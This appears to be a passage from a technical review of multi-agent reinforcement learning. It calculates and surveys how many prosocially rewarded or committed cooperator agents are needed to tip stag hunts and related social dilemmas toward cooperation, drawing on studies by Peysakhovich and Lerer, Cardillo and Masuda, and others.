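The rescaling uses the rewards an agent has received rather than those it could have received. If an agent has never experienced successful cooperation, its range excludes the rewards from cooperating, so it may score well while the whole group does badly. Demir and colleagues also set each agent's separate factor by hand, so the designer has to know beforehand which agents have the most influence.

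## Calculating how many agents tip a stag hunt

Suppose a large population plays the running stag hunt, and every agent meets a random partner each round. From time to time, an agent checks what fraction of the others hunt and takes the action with the higher expected training reward. Selfish learners hunt if more than two-thirds of the population hunts, and prosocial-reward agents with equal weights (s = 0.5) hunt if more than one-third does. Everyone starts by choosing at random, so half the population hunts in the first round. The calculations for this example are original arithmetic, not published results.

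### Three outcomes

When half the population hunts, the prosocially rewarded agents prefer to hunt and the selfish learners prefer to forage. As agents revise their choices, the share that hunts moves from one half towards f, the share of agents that are prosocially rewarded. The outcome depends on which threshold the hunting share crosses on the way.

- If f is below 1/3, the hunting share drops below 1/3 and the prosocial-reward agents give up too. Everyone forages.
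- If f is between 1/3 and 2/3, the hunting share settles at f. The prosocial-reward agents hunt, the selfish learners forage, and neither type wants to switch.
- If f is above 2/3, the hunting share rises past 2/3 and the selfish learners join in. Everyone hunts.

In the middle range, a hunter meets another hunter with probability f, so it earns 2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1 on average. A forager earns 1. The population average is 1 − f(2 − 3f), which is below 1 for every f in this range, so the group earns less than it would if everyone foraged.

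| Prosocial share | Who hunts | Hunters earn | Foragers earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nobody | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Prosocial-reward agents | 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | Prosocial-reward agents | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | Prosocial-reward agents | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | Everyone | 2 | – | 2 |

A designer who raised the share from 0.2 to 0.4 would see the average fall by about a third, and might conclude that prosocial rewards do harm in this game. The gain comes only after the share passes 2/3, in a single jump.

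No single hunter can improve the middle outcome by switching to foraging. At f = 0.5, a hunter and its partner together earn 2 on average, but they would earn only 1 if the hunter switched. An agent that weighs both rewards equally therefore does better to keep hunting as long as the others do. The average reward returns to 1 only if all the hunters stop hunting at the same time.

The loss arises because a lone hunter in this game gives up 2 points and its partner gains nothing. In the previous section's stag hunt, a lone hunter receives 0.5 and its foraging partner 1.75. The selfish threshold there is also 2/3, but the population average in the mixed outcome is 1 + 0.25f + 0.75f². This is above 1 for any f above 0, so even a share of prosocial agents too small to tip the selfish learners raises the average.

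### Changing one assumption at a time

If everyone forages at first, equal-weight agents never start hunting, even if they make up the whole population, because they hunt only when more than a third of the population already does. They can stop a new group from drifting into foraging, but they can't get a group that has already settled on foraging to hunt. If more than two-thirds of the population hunts at the start, no altered agents are needed.

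**Committed cooperators.** These hunt from the first round whatever the others do. If a share x of the remaining agents also hunts at the start, the total is f + (1 − f)x, and the selfish learners join in if this exceeds their hunting threshold p*. The required share is therefore

f > (p* − x)/(1 − x).

In the running example, that means more than 2/3 of the population when all the others forage at the start, and more than 1/3 when half of them hunt.

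From a half-hunting start, a 0.5 share of committed cooperators tips the whole group, but the same share of prosocial-reward agents leaves the group worse off. Both kinds of agent end up hunting, but half of the prosocial-reward agents are still foraging in the first few rounds. By the time they have all learned to hunt, too many selfish learners have stopped hunting.

The share of prosocial-reward agents needed, f, depends on which group learns first. If the prosocial-reward agents finish learning while the selfish learners still act at random, they all hunt along with half of the selfish learners, as committed cooperators would, so f just above 1/3 is enough. If the selfish learners finish first, the hunting share drops to f/2 before the prosocial-reward agents adjust. The prosocial-reward agents then hunt only if f is above 2/3; otherwise everyone forages. Having the selfish learners finish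 first removes the harmful middle outcome but doesn't reduce the number of prosocial-reward agents needed.

If both types revise at random moments but prosocial-reward agents do so twice as often, the share of prosocial-reward agents needed falls only from 0.67 to about 0.64. If they revise ten times as often, it falls to about 0.49. To get the full benefit, a designer has to train the prosocial-reward agents before the selfish learners begin to adapt.

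A milder penalty for hunting alone lowers the selfish threshold, which lowers every required share. The table keeps the other payoffs fixed.

| Lone hunter's payoff | Selfish hunting threshold | Prosocial share needed, half hunting at start | Committed share needed, half hunting at start | Committed share needed, none hunting at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | None | None | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
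| −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

When half the group is hunting and the lone-hunter payoff is just above 0, the group tips toward hunting without any prosocially rewarded agents. If the payoff is just below 0, the share of hunters drifts down unless prosocially rewarded agents make up more than half the population. A small error in estimating the penalty for hunting alone can therefore change the required share from zero to more than half.

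### When agents copy those who earn more

Most published thresholds come from evolutionary game theory, where agents don't work out a best reply but copy others. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, give the most detailed set for committed cooperators. In their model, each agent plays against the others and then compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent. It copies that agent's action with probability

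1 / (1 + e^(−k × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and k is the *selection strength* (β in the paper). If the other agent earned 0.1 more, the probability of copying is 0.52 at k = 1, 0.73 at k = 10 and almost 1 at k = 100.

Under this rule, other agents can copy committed cooperators, but committed cooperators never copy anyone. This gives them an advantage they lack among best-responding agents. At k = 0, the other agents copy whoever they compare themselves with half the time, regardless of payoffs, so even a few committed cooperators would eventually convert everyone. The weaker the selection, the more this one-way copying matters and the less the low initial payoff from hunting matters.

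Cardillo and Masuda first simulated 10,000 agents at k = 10, replacing up to half of them with committed cooperators. In the stag hunt, almost none of the ordinary agents cooperated until the committed share reached about 0.15, and beyond that nearly all did. They then solved equations for an infinitely large population and found a tipping point at about 0.4 for k = 10 and about 0.08 for k = 1, but reported none for k = 100.

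The simulations and the equations use different denominators. In the simulations, 0.15 is a share of the whole population. The equations add committed cooperators to an ordinary population of size 1, as in Masuda (2012), *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*. An added quantity of 0.4 is then 0.4/1.4, or 29% of all agents, and 0.08 is 7%.

The payoffs and starting states may also differ between the simulation and the equations. Cardillo and Masuda say they chose the simulation's payoffs arbitrarily, but they don't report those payoffs or the starting state. The equations appear to use a stag hunt listed in an appendix, which pays 1 for joint hunting, −0.5 for hunting alone, 0.5 for foraging against a hunter and 0 for joint foraging. Its hunting threshold is 1/2, which matches the equations' tipping point without committed cooperators. The thresholds from the equations also guarantee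 cooperation from any starting state, including one where every ordinary agent forages. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 15% and 29% at the same selection strength. Both the simulation and the equations count only ordinary agents in the reported level of cooperation.

The missing threshold at k = 100 is also misleading, because the paper's equation, with the payoffs from the appendix, has a tipping point at an added quantity of about 0.82, or 45% of all agents. Solving the same equation for the stag hunt used as the running example, which Cardillo and Masuda did not study, gives much higher thresholds. The table shows the share of all agents that must be committed cooperators to make full cooperation the only stable outcome.

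| How agents revise | Cardillo and Masuda's stag hunt (hunting threshold 1/2) | Running stag hunt (hunting threshold 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, k = 1 | 6% | 22% |
| Copying, k = 10 | 27% | 54% |
| Copying, k = 100 | 45% | 65% |
| Best reply | 50% | 67% |

Joint hunting has a payoff 1 higher than joint foraging in both games, so the selection strengths are roughly comparable. The differences from the published figures (6% against 7%, and 27% against 29%) probably come from rounding in the paper. As selection gets stronger, the required share approaches the hunting threshold, which is also the share that best-responding agents need if they all start out foraging.

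The low percentages in the first row don't apply to independently trained agents. Independent learners don't see one another's payoffs or copy one another's actions, so committed cooperators can influence them only by making hunting more rewarding.

Cardillo and Masuda also tried *replicator dynamics*, in which an agent copies the action of another agent, chosen with probability proportional to that agent's payoff. Their main text puts the tipping point at an added quantity of 0.3, or 23% of all agents, in all three games at any selection strength, but their appendix gives 0.06 for the stag hunt, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and none for hawk-dove. Solving the appendix's equation at the strongest selection it uses gives 0.06 for the stag hunt, which matches the appendix, but about 0.25 for each of the other two games, which is closer to the main text. At that selection strength, the stag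 hunt therefore tips when the added agents make up about 5% of all agents, and 0.3 is not a reliable general value.

On networks, agents play only with their neighbours. Cardillo and Masuda used 1,000 agents with six neighbours each on average, placed the committed cooperators at random and started all the others as defectors. They compared networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours, where the number varies moderately, and where a few agents have far more than the rest. At k = 10, the stag hunt tipped with a slightly smaller share of committed cooperators on networks than in the randomly mixed population, and the results were otherwise similar.

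### Why the same agents do less in other games

In the prisoner's dilemma, committed cooperators had little effect on the other agents in the randomly mixed simulations. Weaker selection led more of the ordinary agents to cooperate, but the increase was gradual, without a tipping point, as expected when defecting always gives a higher payoff. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a public goods game in which the return grows in proportion to the number of contributors, where best-responding players always end up contributing nothing, whatever the group size or starting point.

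The exception in Cardillo and Masuda's simulations was the network with hubs, where cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose sharply once committed cooperators made up more than a quarter of the population. (The payoff they print for a lone cooperator, 0.5, would make the game hawk-dove, so it is probably a misprint for −0.5.) Each agent's payoff was the total over all its games, so an agent with many neighbours could earn far more than the rest, and others were then more likely to copy it. When Cardillo and Masuda divided the total by the number of neighbours, most of the network's advantage disappeared. The effect therefore depends on agents comparing totals and is unlikely where they judge actions by average reward.

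In hawk-dove, adding committed cooperators reduced cooperation among the ordinary agents, except under weak selection. The hawk-dove game introduced earlier shows why. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, cooperating earns 1 + p and defecting earns 4p − 1, so the two are equal when two-thirds cooperate. If 30% of the population are committed cooperators, only another 37% of the population needs to cooperate to reach that point, so the fraction of ordinary agents that cooperates falls from 67% to 52%. With 50% committed cooperators, it falls to 33%.

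Total cooperation stays at two-thirds throughout, and so does everyone's average payoff. Cardillo and Masuda write that more zealots mean less cooperation in this game, but their measure leaves out the zealots. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) count the whole population in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* and call this case neutral substitution. In their model, total cooperation rises only when committed cooperators alone exceed the share of cooperators in the natural mixture, and by then every ordinary agent defects.

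The way of counting also affects how to read Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023). In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, they modelled agents fixed to cooperate and agents fixed to defect. They concluded that a minority of such agents can bring about full cooperation in both the stag hunt and hawk-dove (which they call snowdrift), although adding more can disrupt it. In hawk-dove, the fixed defectors have this effect. If more than a third of the population in the example above always defects, cooperating pays better for everyone else. All the ordinary agents then cooperate, but total cooperation is below the two-thirds the population would have reached without fixed agents.

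Repetition can change the result for the prisoner's dilemma. In contrast to earlier findings, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) identified tipping points for committed minorities when the same players meet repeatedly. This fits the earlier point that repeated play can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which a committed minority could then tip the group into.

### Why there is no universal percentage

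For best-responding agents in a randomly mixed population, the share of prosocially rewarded agents needed depends on the hunting threshold, how many others already hunt and whether the prosocially rewarded agents hunt from the start. Each of these factors can change the required share from almost zero to most of the population. For agents that copy one another, selection strength also matters. Later studies add noise, the number of hunters needed to catch a stag, the time available and the agents' positions in a network.

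Huang and colleagues model a large population in which random fluctuations occasionally push the share of hunters up or down. If the share of committed hunters exceeds the tipping point, the group is certain to end up hunting. With fewer, the group switches to hunting only after a large enough fluctuation, and the expected wait grows exponentially with a barrier that depends on the distance to the tipping point. In the running stag hunt example, the barrier is proportional to (2/3 − f)², where f is the committed share, so a committed share of 1/3 cuts the barrier to a quarter of its size with no committed hunters. With the noise variance in their model set to 0.1, their formula gives an expected wait about 22,000 times shorter.

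Fluctuations can also return a hunting group to foraging. In the running example, the barriers to switching in each direction are equal when one-third of the population is committed. In the long run, a noisy group spends most of its time foraging below that share and most of its time hunting above it. A share too small to force a change may therefore still produce one eventually, but the wait can be far longer than any practical training run.

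Huang and colleagues also simulated a stag hunt on a 20-by-20 grid with 3 stags and 20 hares. An agent could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, while a stag required several hunters in the same place and gave each of the required hunters 5. Some agents headed for a stag and never changed target. The rest were planners, which inferred the others' targets from their movements, simulated possible futures and chose the prey with the highest expected reward.

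When a stag required only two hunters, the planners did well on their own, and adding committed hunters lowered the group's payoff because those hunters couldn't switch targets when circumstances changed. When it required three or four, a few committed hunters helped but too many did harm. With five or six, each one added helped. With seven or more, committed hunters made no difference until there were enough of them.

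When a stag required three hunters, the group needed a much higher proportion of committed hunters to do well in 10-step episodes than in 50-step ones, because the planners had less time to see where the others were going and join them. In short episodes where all agents followed the same rule and a stag required three to seven hunters, committing for about half the episode and then planning worked better than committing throughout. The agents in this experiment planned with a model of the game instead of learning by trial and error, so the results show how the required proportion varies but not what it would be for trained agents.

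Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, found that in stag hunts with many players, a minority of committed cooperators made it easier for cooperation to start but lowered the level at which it settled. This can happen whenever those who stay behind share in the catch. Once enough agents hunt, the rest have a reason to free-ride, and committed hunters then displace ordinary ones, as they do in hawk-dove. A designer who wants the highest final level of cooperation may therefore need fewer committed agents than one who only wants to ensure that it starts.

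The effect of committed players can depend on their position in the network. Ye and colleagues simulated a coordination game among 84 best-responding players on a network reconstructed from real interactions, and committed 16 of them (19%) to a new action. Players earned something only by matching their neighbours. Only a few others followed when the 16 committed players held the least central positions, but the whole population switched when the 16 held the most central positions, meaning those with many well-connected neighbours.

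In a second simulation, the players sometimes made mistakes, and the 16 committed players kept the central positions. The population switched quickly when coordinating on the new action had twice the payoff of coordinating on the old one. When the payoffs were equal, it didn't switch quickly within the simulated period. Ye and colleagues also show that fewer committed players are needed if people tend to adopt whatever is becoming more popular.

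A network can also contain groups that keep foraging no matter how many agents outside them hunt. In the running stag hunt, a selfish learner hunts only if more than two-thirds of its neighbours hunt. If a cluster of selfish learners all forage, and each has more than a third of its neighbours inside the cluster, none of them has a reason to switch, even when every agent outside is a committed hunter. To tip such a cluster, a designer would have to place altered agents inside it, even if altered agents already make up a large share of the whole population.

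All the thresholds above also assume that the altered agents' share stays fixed and that agents can't choose their action based on whom they meet. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) drops both assumptions in a model where concern for others evolves. In its stag hunt, some agents always cooperate, while less altruistic agents cooperate with them but act partly at random with each other. Unconditional cooperators can therefore count on their partners to cooperate, so they receive the highest payoff in the game and spread until they make up the whole population. In the running example, by contrast, a prosocial-reward agent that hunts among foragers earns less than they do.

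## What trained agents did in stag hunts

The thresholds calculated so far assume that agents know the payoffs or can see who earns more. Trained agents start out knowing neither and learn only from the results of their actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran the most direct tests of whether a prosocial reward still helps such agents, first in the two-action stag hunt and then in games where hunting takes a sequence of moves.

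### Pairs

In the two-action game, Peysakhovich and Lerer used the running example's payoffs but varied the payoff for hunting alone. Their agents learned by *policy gradient*, a method that makes an action more likely when it brings more reward. Each pair contained zero, one or two prosocial-reward agents, which weighted their own and their partner's reward equally (s = 0.5). The pairs started with random settings and played 400 rounds. The results are averages over the last 50 rounds of 300 pairs.

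Selfish pairs did badly. Altering one agent made joint hunting more likely, though not certain, and did almost as much good as altering both.

How close one prosocially rewarded agent comes to matching the effect of two probably depends on the penalty for hunting alone. Suppose both agents start by hunting half the time and learn smoothly, without random noise. Hunting then earns the prosocially rewarded agent 0.5 more than foraging, whatever the penalty. If the lone hunter's payoff is −1, hunting earns the selfish partner 0.5 less than foraging, so the two agents' hunting rates move in opposite directions at the same speed and neither equilibrium is favored. With a milder penalty, both agents learn to hunt, and with a harsher one, both learn to forage. Two prosocially rewarded agents starting from the same point would learn to hunt at any penalty. On this calculation, which is not one of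 Peysakhovich and Lerer's results, adding a second prosocially rewarded agent matters most when the penalty for hunting alone is harsh.

They also argue that a designer who controls one agent and cares only about its payoff may do better by making it prosocial. The agent loses some rounds while its partner learns to hunt, but it gains more from hunting together afterward. This works only if the partner learns, so they advise leaving the agent selfish when the partner adapts too little.

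### Where a few agents can tip a network

Peysakhovich and Lerer then placed five agents on each of two networks, using the same learning method. On the star, one central agent played with four outer agents, who didn't play with one another. On the complete network, every agent played with every other agent. Each agent chose a single action per round and used it in all its games.

In the star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. In the complete network, making one agent prosocial had little effect, and making many agents prosocial did not reliably help.

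Part of the reason is how much each selfish learner depends on the altered agent. An outer agent on the star has one neighbour, the centre, so it does better by hunting once the centre hunts reliably. On the complete network, every agent has four neighbours, and in the running example a selfish learner hunts only if at least three of them do. If the lone-hunter payoff is below −2, it hunts only if all four do.

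An agent's position also affects how strongly the altered reward changes its own behaviour. Suppose the reward gives half its weight to the agent's own payoff and half to the average payoff of the other four, with each payoff averaged over that agent's games. In the running example, the hunting thresholds would be:

| Position | Selfish threshold | Threshold with altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent in a pair | 0.67 | 0.33 |
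| Centre of the star | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Outer agent on the star | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Any agent on the complete network | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The centre's choice determines everything the outer agents earn, so its prosocial reward changes a lot when it hunts. An outer agent affects only a quarter of the centre's payoff and none of the other outer agents' payoffs, so making its reward prosocial barely changes its incentives.

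The last row could explain why altering many agents failed on the complete network. A threshold of 0.53 is still above one half, so even a group of five altered agents would drift into foraging from a random start. For this game, the threshold on a complete network of n agents is the selfish threshold multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so the altered reward has less effect as the group grows. Adding up the others' payoffs instead of averaging them would return the threshold to 0.33, but would also add the extra noise described earlier.

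A designer who can alter only one agent should therefore choose the one whose actions most affect what others earn. Ye and colleagues' simulation supports this choice, because committed players spread a new action much further when they held central positions. On a complete network, all positions are equivalent, so the designer can choose only how many agents to alter.

In the weakest-link game, neither placement nor numbers solved the problem. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5, and each receives

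A × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort,

where A is a multiplier. If A is above 1, any effort level is an equilibrium when all five choose it, and the best is 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran 100 groups for each setting. Coordination on the best equilibrium stayed poor even with a high multiplier and all five agents altered.

Each extra unit of effort lowers a player's payoff by 1 and adds A only if all four others choose at least the new level. If the others choose at random, as they do at the start of training, the chance that all four choose at least 1 is 48%, and the chance that all four choose 5 is 1 in 1,296. Raising effort from 0 to 1 therefore increases the expected payoff if A is above about 2, but raising it from 4 to 5 does so only if A is above 1,296.

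The altered reward in this experiment combined a player's own payoff with the group's average. With equal weights, a unit of effort lowers the player's reward by 0.6 instead of 1, because the average spreads the loss over five players. The multiplier needed to make the last unit worthwhile falls only to about 780. The main obstacle remains, because one player's low effort still wastes everyone else's. Committed players would also have limited effect. With three players fixed at full effort, each of the other two would face one partner who chooses at random, and would still need a multiplier above 6 to make the last unit worthwhile.

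### Games in which hunting takes many moves

Agents in a two-action game always discover hunting, because it is one of the two actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs in four games where agents have to combine small moves to cooperate. Three of these games take place on a 5 × 5 grid.

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** The grid holds two plants and a stag. A plant gives 1 point to whoever steps on it. Stepping on the stag together gives both agents 5 points, while stepping on it alone costs a penalty that the researchers varied. The stag moves towards the nearest agent but can't catch one that keeps moving away.
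- **The plant game.** The paper calls this game Harvest, but it has no connection to the five-agent apple game. Plants start young and later mature. Picking a young plant gives 1 point to the picker, and picking a mature one gives 2 points to both agents.
- **Escalation.** Both agents earn a point each time they step together onto a lit square, and then a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent breaks the streak, the game ends and the other agent pays a penalty proportional to the streak's length.
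- **Escalation Pong.** In this version of the Atari game, every hit earns both players a point. When a player misses the ball, the opponent pays a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far.

All the agents learned from images of the board or screen. Training lasted 200,000 episodes in the first two games, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Pong.

Prosocial rewards improved coordination in all four games, but least in the Markov Stag Hunt and the riskiest versions of the plant game. Harsher penalties reduced coordination. In both escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with the penalty and with the number of agents given prosocial rewards. Pairs in the other two games tended to settle on always cooperating or never cooperating.

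The smooth change makes sense because Escalation is a chain of stag hunts, each riskier than the one before. If the penalty is 1 point per step of the streak, a selfish agent with a streak of 1 should continue if its partner is at least 50% likely to do so. At a streak of 4 the threshold is 80%, and at 9 it is 90%. These thresholds halve for an agent that values its partner's reward as much as its own, provided that neither agent is penalized when both stop at once. Prosocial agents can therefore lengthen the streak a little even if the pair doesn't reach the best outcome.

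Altering one agent helped in the plant game but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what agents discover while they still move at random. In the plant game, an untrained agent often reaches a mature plant by chance and discovers that mature plants give more reward. If one agent then learns to wait, more plants survive to maturity, so its partner makes the same discovery more often.

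An altered agent also loses little by waiting. In a simplified version of the game, two rushing agents are equally likely to reach a young plant first, and mature plants never die. If both rush, each earns 0.5 on average. If only one rushes, it earns 1 and the agent that waits earns 0. An agent that weights its own and its partner's rewards equally values both outcomes at 0.5, so it loses nothing by waiting when its partner rushes, which makes it close to a committed cooperator.

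The Markov Stag Hunt has neither advantage. The stag moves toward the nearest agent, so that agent is likely to run into it while its partner is elsewhere. If the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, the two meet on the stag only 4% of the time. With a penalty of 1, a selfish agent that steps on the stag then loses 0.76 points on average. An equal-weight agent still loses 0.28 points, because its partner gains nothing when it is penalized. Both kinds of agent learn to avoid the stag before they can learn to hunt it.

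Giving both agents prosocial rewards works better than rewarding only one that way, because each then has a reason to join a partner whom the stag is about to reach. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they were so unlikely to step on it together by chance.

### Do richer environments favour foraging?

Later experiments with selfish learners suggest that exploration can be a larger obstacle than the payoffs. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) adapted grid software that Nesterov-Rappoport wrote for *The Evolution of Trust* (2022). A joint catch gave each agent 25 points, a plant gave 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. An episode ended once both agents had received a reward or a penalty, so it resembled a single round of the two-action game.

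They built eight versions of the game by fixing or randomising three features: where the agents started, where the stag started and how it moved. The stag either moved randomly or followed the nearest agent. In each version they trained five pairs with PPO, a newer policy-gradient method that limits how much behaviour can change in one update. A pair would have earned 50 points per episode by only hunting together and 4 by only foraging. In five versions the pairs earned well over 4 but never settled at 50, so they mixed hunting with foraging. In the other three they almost always foraged. Longer training and a search for better settings didn't change this.

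Whether pairs learned to hunt apparently depended most on how the stag moved, which affects how often untrained agents meet it together. Pairs hunted in all four versions where the stag followed an agent, and foraged in three of the four where it moved at random. Yasir and colleagues conclude that more complex environments push learners towards the safe equilibrium, but that fits their results less well. One of the three versions where pairs foraged had only a single random feature, while two of the versions where they hunted had two.

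The payoffs can't explain why the agents foraged. In a two-action game with the same rewards, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than 12% of the time. The paper calls foraging risk-dominant, but by the usual definition hunting is. To check what skilled hunters would earn, Yasir and colleagues first trained agents without any reward for plants, then paired them with foragers in the three failed versions. The measured payoffs imply that a skilled hunter would do better by hunting even if its partner hunted only 20% of the time, since the thresholds were between 11% and 19%.

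Altering everyone's reward might not have helped either. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it ended up foraging in the same three versions. A prosocial reward gives agents a reason to hunt, but they still have to learn how. A temporary change to the game worked much better. For 500 rounds of training, the researchers removed the reward for plants and added a small penalty for every step. After the original rules were restored, the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than foragers. The designer of a game like this may get more from a training phase that teaches hunting than from adding prosocially rewarded agents.

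The chasing stag made hunting hard to learn in Peysakhovich and Lerer's game, but it led selfish pairs to hunt in the 2024 versions. The rewards may explain the difference, since a joint catch in the later game was worth 25 times the penalty and could make up for many failed attempts. A chasing stag can also be easier to learn with than one that wanders or flees, even if it is bad for lone hunters.

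### Moral rewards in the iterated game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired selfish learners with agents trained on rewards modelled on ethical theories. In their stag hunt, each agent's payoff is 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, its payoff is 1 and the defector's is 4. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. The agents remembered the previous round's actions and kept a running estimate of how much reward each action would bring. They tried random actions less often as the rounds went on.

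A "utilitarian" agent learned from the sum of both payoffs, equivalent to a prosocial weight of 0.5. Two others don't fit the definition of a prosocial-reward agent, because their rewards ignored the partner's payoff. The "kindness" agent received a bonus for every cooperative move, and the "deontological" agent received a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. A fourth kind combined the kindness bonus with a reward for equality. Any two agents from these four kinds cooperated with each other in every run.

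Prosocially rewarded agents paired with a selfish learner reached mutual cooperation in a little over 55% of runs. In up to 43% of runs, the selfish learner defected while its prosocial partner cooperated. Pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual defection 36% of the time.

Those defections were mistakes rather than exploitation, because cooperating with a reliable cooperator earns 5 and defecting earns 4. The utilitarian agent was close to a committed cooperator, since cooperating raises the pair's total in this game even against a defector. A selfish learner should eventually have joined it, but the utilitarian agent probably became reliable too late. Against a partner who acts at random, both actions earn 3 on average, so the selfish learner had no reason to prefer cooperation early on. By the time its partner had become reliable, it was exploring much less and may have stuck with whichever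 action had looked slightly better. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem assumes that a partner keeps learning until it responds, and these agents may have stopped too soon.

Tennant and colleagues also tested a reward based only on equality. It gives an agent 1 whenever both players earn the same and 0.4 when one cooperates alone, so mutual defection is rewarded as much as mutual cooperation. Two such agents ended in mutual defection in 48% of runs, and an equality agent paired with a selfish learner did so in 42%. These trained agents showed the weakness calculated earlier for rewards with a 45° target. The equality agents were still slowly changing when training ended, so longer runs might have produced different percentages.

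### Letting selfish agents give reward away

Another approach keeps every agent selfish but lets it give away some of its own reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) added an optional gift of 10 points to the two-action stag hunt in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*. They trained agents with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much each action will earn, and counted how many of 1,024 runs ended in joint hunting. The lone-hunter payoff was −6 in all games except the two-player ones in the first three rows.

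| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, lone hunter gets −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Pair, lone hunter gets −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Pair, lone hunter gets −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Complete network of three | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Complete network of four | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Pair playing ten rounds in a row | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous and slightly hurt where it was least dangerous. Even at best, more than three-quarters of the runs with gifts had no joint hunting. The benefit shrank as the group grew, from about 13 percentage points in a pair to 4 among three agents and 2 among four.

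In a single round, giving always lowers the giver's payoff, so agents learn to stop. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the original game's equilibria stay the same. They argue that early gifts make hunting less risky. But in a single simultaneous round, a gift arrives whether its receiver hunts or forages, so it can't directly make hunting the better reply. Alternatively, unlearning the gift actions may shift agents' behaviour at random, so that some pairs end up hunting. That would fit the with-gift results for pairs, which stay near 20% at every penalty.

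Gifting has a practical advantage over prosocial rewards because nobody has to make the agents care about others, though someone still has to add the gift action to the game. These figures don't show which approach works better, because Wang and colleagues didn't test prosocial rewards and Peysakhovich and Lerer used a different learning method.

### What later work has repeated

Selfish learners' failure in risky stag hunts is well supported. Wang and colleagues found it again with deep Q-networks, and the agents' success rates without gifts fell as fully connected groups grew from two agents to four. Yasir and colleagues confirmed with PPO that a grid can make hunting hard to discover, though they disagree with the earlier paper about the chasing stag.

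The claim that one prosocial-reward agent can change which equilibrium a pair reaches has less support. The closest independent test is Tennant and colleagues' experiment with a utilitarian agent, which used a different learning method and a game in which cooperating helps the partner even if the partner doesn't cooperate. It only partly supports the claim, because the selfish learner often failed to respond.

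Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper is the source for the comparison between the star and the complete network, the weakest-link result, and the effect of one altered agent in the grid games and Pong. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of these experiments with newer algorithms or larger groups.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how strongly agents avoid risk in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, with payoffs that put the hunting threshold at exactly one half. The less cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 points as a team, while the most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. When the researchers disturbed a partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply and the hare hunters' barely changed. None of these agents had a prosocial reward, but the results suggest that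 the number of prosocial agents a group needs also depends on how cautious its selfish learners are.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine copies of itself, with one reward for the whole team. In separate tests of collective action, the model's cooperation didn't improve uniformly over training. Because every agent was trained on the team reward, the study can't show how a few such agents would affect selfish ones.

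The experiments that mixed prosocially rewarded agents with selfish learners in stag hunts used groups of two or five, so the smallest prosocial share they tested was one-fifth.

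## How many agents, and of which kind, in commons and public goods games

A selfish learner in a stag hunt gains by joining the hunters once there are enough of them. In Cleanup, it gains by staying in the orchard once enough others clean, and in Harvest, it can strip a patch that everyone else has spared. Altered agents in Cleanup and Harvest therefore have to do the cooperative work themselves or make defection less profitable. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues tested both approaches in groups of five. One envious agent was enough in Harvest, but guilt worked in Cleanup only if most or all of the agents had it.

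### A single punisher in Harvest

Giving all five agents a guilt penalty made them slightly better than selfish learners at sustaining the apples. Envy made a much larger difference. Groups with envious agents ate more apples, ate them later in the episode and earned a higher total reward. The effect appeared even with one envious agent among four selfish learners.

An envy weight of 5, the value used in the strongest results, makes an agent quick to fine others. In a group of five, each point by which another agent leads lowers the envious agent's reward by 1.25 points. If all four others are ahead, firing the beam lowers its reward by 1 point directly and by another 3.75 because it falls one point further behind the three agents it didn't hit. In a one-shot comparison, fining therefore raises the envious agent's reward once the target is about four points ahead.

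Selfish learners can connect the fine with over-harvesting because they tend to be fined while they are still doing it. They may also learn to keep away from the punisher, which spreads the harvesters out and gives each patch more time to recover.

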